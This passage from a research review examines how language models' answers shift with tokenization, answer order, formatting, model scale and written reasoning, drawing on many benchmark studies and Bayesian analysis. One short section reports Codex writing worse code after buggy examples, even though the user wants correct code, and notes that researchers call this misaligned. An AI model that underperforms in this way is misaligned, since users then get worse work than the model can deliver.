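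### The same text cut into different tokens

The same text can be given to a model as different sequences of tokens. A tokenizer normally divides a text in one fixed way, but its vocabulary allows many others, such as splitting "cat" into "c" and "at". A model that depended only on the text would give the same answer for every division.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on English prompts split into tokens at random. Averaged over 20 tests, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. The losses were larger on multiple-choice questions than on short written answers. The robustness appeared during instruction tuning. Base models did much worse when generating text and produced garbled words, apparently imitating what looked like misspellings in the prompt.

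Random division changes tokens throughout the prompt, yet it lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only 3.7 points. When Su and colleagues changed one character between examples, the same model's score moved by up to 25 points. The set-ups differ, but unfamiliar tokens alone are unlikely to cause such a large change. This supports the earlier suggestion that a separator matters mainly because it keeps the examples apart.

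Models are less robust in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages, including English. When the text was randomly divided into tokens, Gemma-3-12B lost an average of 9.9% of its usual accuracy, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. Splitting the text into single characters increased the losses to 20.9%, 16.1% and 41.0%. Random division also made the models' internal states less useful for matching sentences with their translations, so it affects how the models represent a sentence as well as how they answer.

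They also compared three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the loss from random division as a percentage of usual accuracy:

| Test | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 21.1 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MLQA (finding answers in a passage) | 14.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | unreliable | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Multi-ARC (school science) | unreliable | 8.5 | 7.2 |

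The smallest model often ignored the instructions on the multiple-choice tests, so its losses there mean little. MGSM gives the fairest comparison because all three sizes had nearly the same usual accuracy on it, between 44% and 46%. The loss was still smaller in the larger models, but most of it remained.

Random division also makes a prompt longer, which could cause errors on its own. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi used only divisions with nearly the usual number of tokens. Accuracy on Multi-ARC fell from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. They conclude that the loss largely persists, but it averaged only about 2.8 points over the 24 languages in this test. The scores with the usual division match those of Qwen3-8B, which lost 6.5 points under unrestricted random division. Divisions of nearly the usual length also change fewer tokens, so the test can't fully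 separate the effect of prompt length from that of the division itself.

### Which models the findings cover

All these models except Chinchilla have openly available weights, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. Patching requires access to internal states, which companies don't give to users of their commercial models. The full two-stage account is based on two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and one prompt layout. Wong and colleagues therefore don't show whether the correctness signal persists when the separator or casing changes.

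The three studies that traced the answer letter also had the model produce it immediately after the prompt. A model that reasons first can write out the content of its choice before naming a letter. Much of the first stage would then appear in the visible text, but the model would still have to bind that content to a letter.

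## What theory says about order and format

The experiments show that a model's answers change with order and format, but not whether a good predictor should ignore order and format. Judging that requires a standard of comparison, which for few-shot examples is usually a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a probability for each possible explanation of its data and updates those probabilities as the data arrive.

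### Three coin flips in two orders

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and a learner starts by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting point as a Beta(1, 1) distribution. After $t$ flips, $h$ of them heads, the learner's forecast is

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{1+h}{2+t}$$

The table follows the forecast through the same three results in two orders:

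| Order of results | At the start | After one flip | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The forecasts differ along the way because the learner has seen different results by then. They agree at the end because the formula contains only the counts. The learner also gives both sequences the same probability in advance, since 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 both equal 1/12. This is exchangeability, which in general requires

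$$P(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = P(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$ of the observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that exchangeability is an assumption about how the data arose, not about the network that processes them. The assumption holds for coin flips but not for daily temperatures. A Bayesian learner that assigns some probability to a trend should take order into account.

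### The martingale test

Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether this works as Bayesian learning does. They did not reshuffle any examples. They checked a consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

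The forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one made from the same data. After heads, heads, tails, the coin learner gives the fourth flip a 3/5 chance of heads. To forecast the fifth flip without seeing the fourth, it averages over both outcomes of the fourth: 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5.

The researchers illustrate why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company uses a model to generate the other 50 results, one at a time. If the forecast for a patient changes on average after the model has generated results for some of the others, the model is using its own made-up results as evidence.

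In the main experiment, they gave models 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and repeatedly had them write 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the share of heads drifted, and whether each flip was linked more closely to the next flip than to later ones. They compared the results with the range expected from the coin learner above. Other tests used numbers drawn from a bell curve and written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

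| Data | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25 | mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 on two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | 100 | more frequent departures |
| Bell-curve numbers | 50 | clear departures in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses | 40 | departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The failures on short continuations are better evidence for this than those on long ones, where, as the researchers point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100.

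Passing the test also doesn't establish exchangeability, although failing it rules exchangeability out. For example, a predictor that starts at 1/2 and moves its forecast halfway towards each new result satisfies the martingale property exactly, because its next forecast equals its current one on average. Yet it gives heads a probability of 44% after heads, heads, tails and 81% after tails, heads, heads. So a model could have a strong recency bias, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, and still pass.

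A learner can depart from the ideal without becoming sensitive to order. One that starts from poor assumptions, or counts every flip twice, still gives the same forecast after any reordering. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly updated as Bayesian learners do, and that most deviations came from poor starting assumptions. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open models 100 flips and found that the smaller ones often reacted too little and the larger ones too much. Only a test that reorders the data can measure order sensitivity directly.

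### The price of an order effect

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail exact exchangeability and ask how much the failure costs. They measure cost by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. If $b$ is the Bayesian forecast and $q_g$ the model's forecast under order $g$, the expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g)$. Averaged over orders, it splits into two parts:

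$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J, \qquad J \geq 0$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the average of the model's forecasts over all the orders, and $J$ is the extra loss from using a single order instead of that average. If the model's forecasts don't depend on order, $J = 0$.

After two heads and two tails, the coin learner forecasts a 50% chance of heads. Suppose a model with a recency bias forecasts 40% when the tails come last and 60% when the heads come last. The expected log loss of each forecast is 0.029 bits higher than that of the ideal forecast. Averaging the two forecasts gives exactly 50% and removes this extra loss, so all of it is due to order.

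On real coin sequences of 256 flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per forecast for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Averaging over orders brought the 7-billion-parameter model's divergence down to 0.002 bits. However, Chlon and colleagues computed that figure with the two forecasts swapped, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the loss averaging removed. With short sequences, the averaged forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, which would give tails zero probability after a single head.

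Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders of eight examples brought smaller gains on MMLU. Log loss fell only from 0.7235 to 0.7212, and accuracy stayed at about 70%. Of the 359 questions the averaged forecast got wrong, the model got 319 wrong under every order tested, and averaging can't correct such errors. Order mattered more when the model had to answer using 3 to 60 retrieved passages. Averaging over orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss there by 0.104 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by only a tenth of that.

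The argument shows that a model can be sensitive to order and still forecast nearly as well as a Bayesian learner, but not that the sensitivity is harmless to someone who needs one answer. In the example above, the added log loss is just 0.029 bits, but the more probable outcome changes from tails to heads. When two outcomes are almost equally likely, switching which one is ahead barely changes the log loss but still counts as a full flip in the flip rate. Chlon and colleagues also prove that large, persistent differences between orders must raise the log loss, so their argument doesn't apply to swings of tens of points.

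### How order enters a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no built-in rule that reordered examples or options must give the same answer. In each layer, an attention head computes a weighted sum of information from the tokens available to it:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \leq i} w_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information from token $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives it. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so order has to enter in another way.

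One way order can affect a model's output is through positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Chlon and colleagues changed only the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the count at the beginning of each example. The variance of the model's forecasts across orders fell 21-fold, although log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The model therefore uses the same position information both where order matters and where it should not.

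They also trained small transformers from scratch and found practically no order sensitivity without positional encoding. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the problem. But they had built these models so that only a positional encoding could make the output depend on order. Ordinary language models also get order information from the causal mask, the limit $j \leq i$ in the sum, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens.

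With one layer and no positional encoding, the last token would receive the same sum whatever the order of the tokens before it. With more layers, it receives states that already depend on what came before each token. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without positional encodings. The models predicted text almost equally well (perplexities of 13.05 and 13.10). Probes could read a token's position from the states of the model without encodings. When the researchers shuffled the text before a token, that model's loss on the token rose from about 4 to 11. But a model without a causal mask failed to learn when they removed its encodings. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports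 that even an untrained causal model with random weights carries information about position.

In the liquid metal question, the mask affects every option. The table shows what the model has processed before it reaches each one, first in the original order and then with iron and tin exchanged:

| Option | Before it in the original order | Before it after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | question | question, tin, mercury, copper |
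| Mercury | question, iron | question, tin |
| Copper | question, iron, mercury | question, tin, mercury |
| Tin | question, iron, mercury, copper | question |

In the original order, the model encodes iron at A without any information about tin at D. Swapping iron and tin can change the states of all four options, including the two that stay in place. If the question asked which metal melts at the lowest temperature, the state at A could describe iron but not how it compares with the other options. The model can still compare all four at the final token, but it has to use states that it formed in different contexts.

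Ok and Lee tested this explanation against another, that the layout is unfamiliar to the models. Putting a reading passage after the question and options lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. If unfamiliarity caused the drop, examples in that layout should help, but five of them raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Instruction-tuned models also lost about as much as their base versions, though this doesn't rule out unfamiliarity from the earlier training that both versions share. Repeating the options after the passage, where the model can use the passage to process them, recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points.

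Models without a causal mask lost only 0.02 points. However, a small loss is informative only if a model can do the task, because a model that guesses is equally accurate in any order. Xiang and colleagues found a similar contrast for few-shot examples, as reported earlier.

A causal architecture permits order effects but does not make large ones inevitable, because a model can still learn to disregard order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then tested them with each person's earlier trials in 50 random orders. The predictions barely changed when the trials were independent, but they did change, as they should, when each offer depended on the previous answer.

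### A limit on how far the output can move

Changes in spacing or punctuation need a different analysis, because they replace tokens as well as moving them. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a smooth function of its internal state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the states produced by two equivalent prompts, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the correct next token $y$. They derive the approximate bound

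$$\left|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \left\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right\| \cdot \left\|h_1 - h_0\right\|$$

The first factor on the right is the steepest rate at which the log probability can change, and the second is the distance between the two states. If the rate is 0.05 and the distance is 70, the log probability could change by up to 3.5. This corresponds to a factor of about 33 in the probability, enough to lower a correct answer's probability from 90% to below 3%.

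In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the model's internal states for equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, where the states for pictures of the same kind of object move closer together, and conclude that language models are sensitive because they push equivalent prompts apart. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the classifier's states to a common length before measuring, which limits any distance to 2, and evidently did not do so for the language model. Some of the growth may therefore reflect larger state values in later layers.

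The bound has other limits:

- It assumes that the function is nearly straight between the two states. That is plausible when they are close together and doubtful at the distances Liu and Chu found.
- It covers one next token, not a whole reply or the choice between several options.
- It is only a ceiling. If the two states differ in a direction that hardly affects the answer, the output may barely move, however high the ceiling is.

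The bound has some practical relevance, since within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. The 11 models tested were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

Liu and Chu also ranked edits by how far they moved the model's internal state. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved it furthest, followed by changes to spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing words with close equivalents. Edits that shifted tokens out of alignment with the original prompt moved it further than synonym swaps did. Edits that leave every word intact can therefore move the internal state further than edits that replace words. The ranking doesn't show which edits changed the most answers.

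### Format as evidence about the source

Models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and its layout often carries information. A neatly numbered question may come from a textbook, and one with stray symbols from a badly copied web page. A good predictor of what comes next should take that into account, although the analysis so far has treated any reaction to format as a defect.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes this argument in general form, without applying it to punctuation. A text reflects its author's beliefs and aims, so a model can predict it better by inferring what sort of author wrote it. To illustrate, Andreas trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author, each believing a different set of statements. The text never named the author's type, but a probe could identify it with 98% accuracy from the network's state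 halfway through an article. Setting the network's starting state to the average for one type made it write that type's statements 89% of the time. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) makes the milder claim that prompts influence which task a model infers.

Some evidence of imitation comes from computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's researchers placed three solved problems before a new one. Their model, Codex, wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers attribute this to Codex continuing a prompt with similar code. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little.

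Other failures after buggy code may have a different cause. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that success rates on one test fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3% when models had to continue a program containing a possible bug. The most common failures were continuing as if the bug were absent and not finding a way around it. A model could fail in either way without inferring anything about the author. A bug is also much stronger evidence of a careless author than a semicolon is.

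How large a reaction could format justify? Suppose that a careful source gives the right answer 95% of the time and a careless one 60%, and that both kinds are equally common. One format is four times as likely to come from the careful source, and another is four times as likely to come from the careless one. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| | Format typical of the careful source | Format typical of the careless source |
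|---|---|---|
| Probability that the source is careful | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of the right answer | 88% | 67% |
| The same, after five correctly solved examples | 94% | 85% |

Format can therefore justify a large change in confidence. If a tester samples answers at random, it can also justify a drop in accuracy from 88% to 67%. But likelihood scoring takes the most probable answer, which is the same in every cell, so accuracy doesn't change. The choice would change only if the inferred source favored a particular wrong answer, as it might on a question with a popular misconception. Correct examples should also weaken the effect, because they are direct evidence that the source knows its subject.

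The largest swings don't fit this pattern. In the most extreme case Sclar and colleagues found, LLaMA-2-70B scored only 4% on a task with two choices. A careless author would make mistakes but wouldn't reverse nearly every answer. If certain formats signaled reliable sources, similar models should also benefit from the same formats, but Sclar and colleagues found little agreement even between closely related models.

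Blurred boundaries between examples, suggested earlier as the cause of the separator results, could explain a large loss of accuracy. But the model's inference would then be mistaken, because the repeated field names still mark the boundaries.

Changes in tone are easier to defend. Samanta and colleagues gave models the same social conflicts written in neutral, conceding and defensive styles. The style carries information about the person writing but none about the correct verdict. The models' replies changed, with more reassurance for people who conceded fault, but the verdicts may not have changed significantly. These styles differ in wording, not punctuation, but the same distinction between tone and verdict would suit formatting, so a casual layout could reasonably get a casual reply with the same answer.

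Someone who asks a question in a sloppy format usually wants the correct answer, even if the model is right to infer that a sloppy author would have answered wrongly. The Codex researchers call a model misaligned when it writes worse code than it can, despite being able to tell that the user wants better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) similarly classes continuing buggy code as unwanted imitation, although doing so may better predict the training text.

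## Whether scale and reasoning reduce the effect

Buggy examples had a stronger effect on Codex, the coding model described above, as model size increased. But larger models also answer more questions correctly, so fewer of their choices should be close enough for a stray character to change. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

The experiments compare small and large models of one family, older and newer models, and models with and without written reasoning. These comparisons are easy to confuse because two models can differ in all three ways, as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5 do.

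### Fifteen changes to eight models

*Brittlebench*, revised in October 2026, tested six open models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC. Its researchers made fifteen kinds of change, in four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, dropped common words, merged words, split words and two kinds of extra spacing.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
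- Added context is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases reword the question in one of three ways.

Only the padding and extra spacing are formatting changes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six tests. The models were given no few-shot examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
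|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The researchers' conclusion that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones holds for word-level changes, which lowered every model's score by between 6 and 9 points, but not for padding. Padding, the group closest to a pure change of format, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points, Claude's by 1.9 and GPT-5's by 0.8.

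The small losses are less certain than they look. GPT-5's loss of 0.8 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0 to 10.9, because the result depends on which tests are averaged. On a subset of three tests, padding lowered Claude's score by 4.7 points.

The word-level group mixes typos with spacing, so it helps to look at the spacing changes separately:

| Model | Spaces around punctuation | Runs of spaces | Padding with spaces | Padding with line breaks | Padding with quotation marks |
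|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.2 | 6.5 | -1.5 | -1.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | -0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | -0.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | -0.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 21.6 |

A negative number is a gain. Claude's whole word-level loss of 6.5 points comes from runs of extra spaces. These change more than the layout, because the published settings insert up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, and many of the gaps fall inside words. Spaces placed only around punctuation lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by about a point or less.

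GPT-5 is the exception, with a loss of 3.7 points. It lost at least 3.5 points under all twelve changes outside the padding group, including some that hardly affected Claude. Because the loss is about the same for each change, it may come from a difference between the runs rather than the spaces, although the paper doesn't discuss this. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, a setting that allows very little reasoning. Its accuracy on the unaltered questions was 74.0%, lower than that of all three Qwen models.

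Quotation marks did the most harm to the small models, probably in part because the software couldn't read some of their answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, and to 10.7% with few-shot examples in the prompt. Guessing would give about 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so at 10.7% the model must often have failed to put a valid letter where the software looked for one. *Format Sensitivity Index*, which collected 140,000 replies from four instruction-tuned models, also found that accuracy differences between prompt layouts depended strongly on whether the software could parse an answer. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they keep to the answer format when the prompt looks odd.

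### The share of variance

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of a model's success or failure depends on the version of the question. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of it. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\right)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\right]}_{\text{between versions of a question}}$$

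The brittleness score is the last part divided by the total. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that many questions are unstable. Here are two hypothetical models, each taking 100 questions in many versions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80 | 40 |
| Right in half of the versions | 20 | 20 |
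| Always wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance between versions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brittleness score | 56% | 20% |

Both models have 20 unstable questions, but X scores almost three times as high because there are no questions it always gets wrong. The score therefore tends to rise as a model approaches full marks, so it is a poor way to compare a strong model with a weak one.

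The prompt's share also reflects all fifteen changes, including typos and personas, not just format. The researchers ran each version only once, so they can't separate the effect of a change from the noise between identical runs. They therefore call the share an upper bound.

### Larger models of one family

In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters halved the loss from padding. In Qwen3, the loss rose from 7.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 16.5 at 8 billion, then fell to 5.4 at 32 billion. Quotation marks caused almost all of the 8-billion model's loss. With the other two kinds of padding, it lost less than the 32-billion model.

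The results for answer position are similarly uneven. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved every correct MMLU answer to A, then B, C and D, as Zheng and colleagues had done in 2023. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions with thinking mode off.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step by step, no examples |
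|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up significantly reduces position bias. Their results for direct answers support this only in that the smallest model had a larger gap than the rest. Among the larger models, the one with 235 billion parameters had almost twice the gap of the one with 8 billion. When the Qwen models reasoned step by step, however, the gap shrank steadily with size.

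The 30- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen models differ from the other three in design as well as size. They are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such models are generally more sensitive to format than dense models, which use all of their parameters for each token. The paper suggests that a small change in the prompt may send the text through different parts of the model. That might explain some of the irregularity in the table, although the study varied letter case and separators but not answer position.

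Their study covers 50 open models and looks at how a model's score for the right answer depends on combinations of words in the question and options. If a combination has the effect $I$ under one format and $I'$ under another, its instability is

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{\left(|I| + |I'|\right)/2}$$

This measure is 0 if the format makes no difference and 2 if the effect vanishes or changes sign. Averaged over the important combinations, it fell as models grew within each series. But even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 1.27, equivalent to an effect shrinking to less than a quarter of its size. Most of the effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. So larger models may keep their answers mainly because the right option has a larger lead, as in the margin account, while their internal processing still changes a good deal.

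*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* compared model sizes on V\*Bench, a test of questions about high-resolution images. It used 48 formats and rotated the answer options to average out the effect of their order.

| Model | Average accuracy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5% | 2.7 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.4% | 3.9 points |
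| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1% | 4.2 points |

The larger Qwen model was less sensitive to formatting than the smaller one, the larger Gemma model was more sensitive, and the two GPT-5.2 models were about equally sensitive. (The paper's text gives a range of 7.1 points for the smaller Qwen model, but its minimum and maximum are 9.1 points apart.) The smaller Qwen model still beat the larger one under 7 of the 48 formats. The smaller Gemma model's narrow range may only reflect its low accuracy, which leaves little room for a format to lower it further.

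Other comparisons are just as mixed. When Su and colleagues changed the separator between examples, the spread was narrower for Llama-3.1-70B than for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but wider on CommonsenseQA. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which tested models that don't write strictly left to right, changed the markers around a programming task and found larger effects in smaller models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) states that instability does not vanish with scale, but its figures are for Llama-2 chat models and differently worded prompts.

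Few of these studies compare models of different sizes at equal accuracy. The tokenization test by Ghosh and Jyothi did so on school mathematics, where larger models had only a slightly smaller performance loss.

### Newer models

Newer models are often larger, but *Brittlebench* includes two Llama models of the same size. Padding lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 6.7 points and the older Llama-3.1-70B's by 10.5. Line breaks at the ends of the prompt lowered the older model's score by 8.1 points but did not lower the newer one's. Word-level changes lowered both scores by about the same amount.

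A more specific improvement appeared between two generations of Alibaba's image models. Some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and letter of "(A)" into one token, so the letter never appears in the prompt as its own token. According to *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, formats with this problem lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by an average of 18.3 points, while its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, did 0.9 points better with them. In the newer model, the initial representation of the merged token was no closer to that of the plain letter than in the older one, so the newer model must have learned to connect the two in later processing.

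The accuracy gap between answer positions on MMLU has also narrowed since 2023. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by 13 points depending on where Zheng and colleagues put the right answer. In a nearly identical test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points when it answered directly. The gap can still be large in languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. It was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic, while Qwen3-32B's gap in English was 2.9.

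Long lists of options also remain a weakness. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), Gemma 4 12B flipped on 2.7% of banking questions with two options and 7.7% with twenty. The older Qwen3-8B flipped on 17.0% with twenty.

Few tests cover models from the second half of 2026. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reordered and reworded choices between risky prospects for models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 and for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored far higher than the others on the paper's scale, but the paper describes high scores as stability in one place and near-zero scores as near-zero instability in another. Because of this contradiction, the results can't yet show whether the newest models are steadier.

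### A law exam with shuffled answers

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, an American exam with five options per question. The main comparison used 1,037 questions from ten past exams, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. In a separate experiment, each model answered every question five times in the same order.

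| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right in one order only | Same answer in all five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
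| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% | 44.6% |

Shuffling didn't significantly change any model's accuracy. It did change at least a quarter of the results for the last two models, which are small ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1.

Ku attributes these changes to randomness rather than position, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. That argument is weak, because a preference for some positions would also produce roughly equal numbers of both changes under a random shuffle.

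The repeated runs are better evidence. If five answers to a question are not all the same, at least 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. The 7-billion-parameter model gave mixed answers on 64.7% of questions, so two runs on identical input must have disagreed on at least 26% of questions on average. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the minimum is 22%. After the shuffle, 29.7% and 25.0% of their results changed, which is not much higher. The two measures don't match exactly, because a switch between wrong options counts as a disagreement but not as a changed result. Still, much of the instability would probably have appeared without any shuffling.

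For GPT-5 the same calculation gives a minimum of 2.9%, more than the 0.5% that changed after the shuffle. The paper doesn't explain why the repeated runs were noisier than the shuffling test, but there is no sign of an order effect in GPT-5 beyond the noise.

The models may have seen the past exams during training, but the results were similar on a 77-question exam released after every model's training cutoff. On that exam, the six larger models each switched between right and wrong answers on one to four questions, while the two small models did so on 29 and 21.

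### Thinking on and off

The law exam shows that reasoning models can be very steady, but it does not establish that reasoning is the cause. The two small models also wrote out long chains of reasoning, yet their answers changed often. Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy to 95.5% and 95.4%, but did not shuffle the options in those runs. Doing both would show whether the same model becomes less steady when it answers without reasoning first.

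*Brittlebench* made such a comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, dropped words and runs of spaces:

| | Unaltered | Altered | Loss | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points | 35% |
| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points | 34% |

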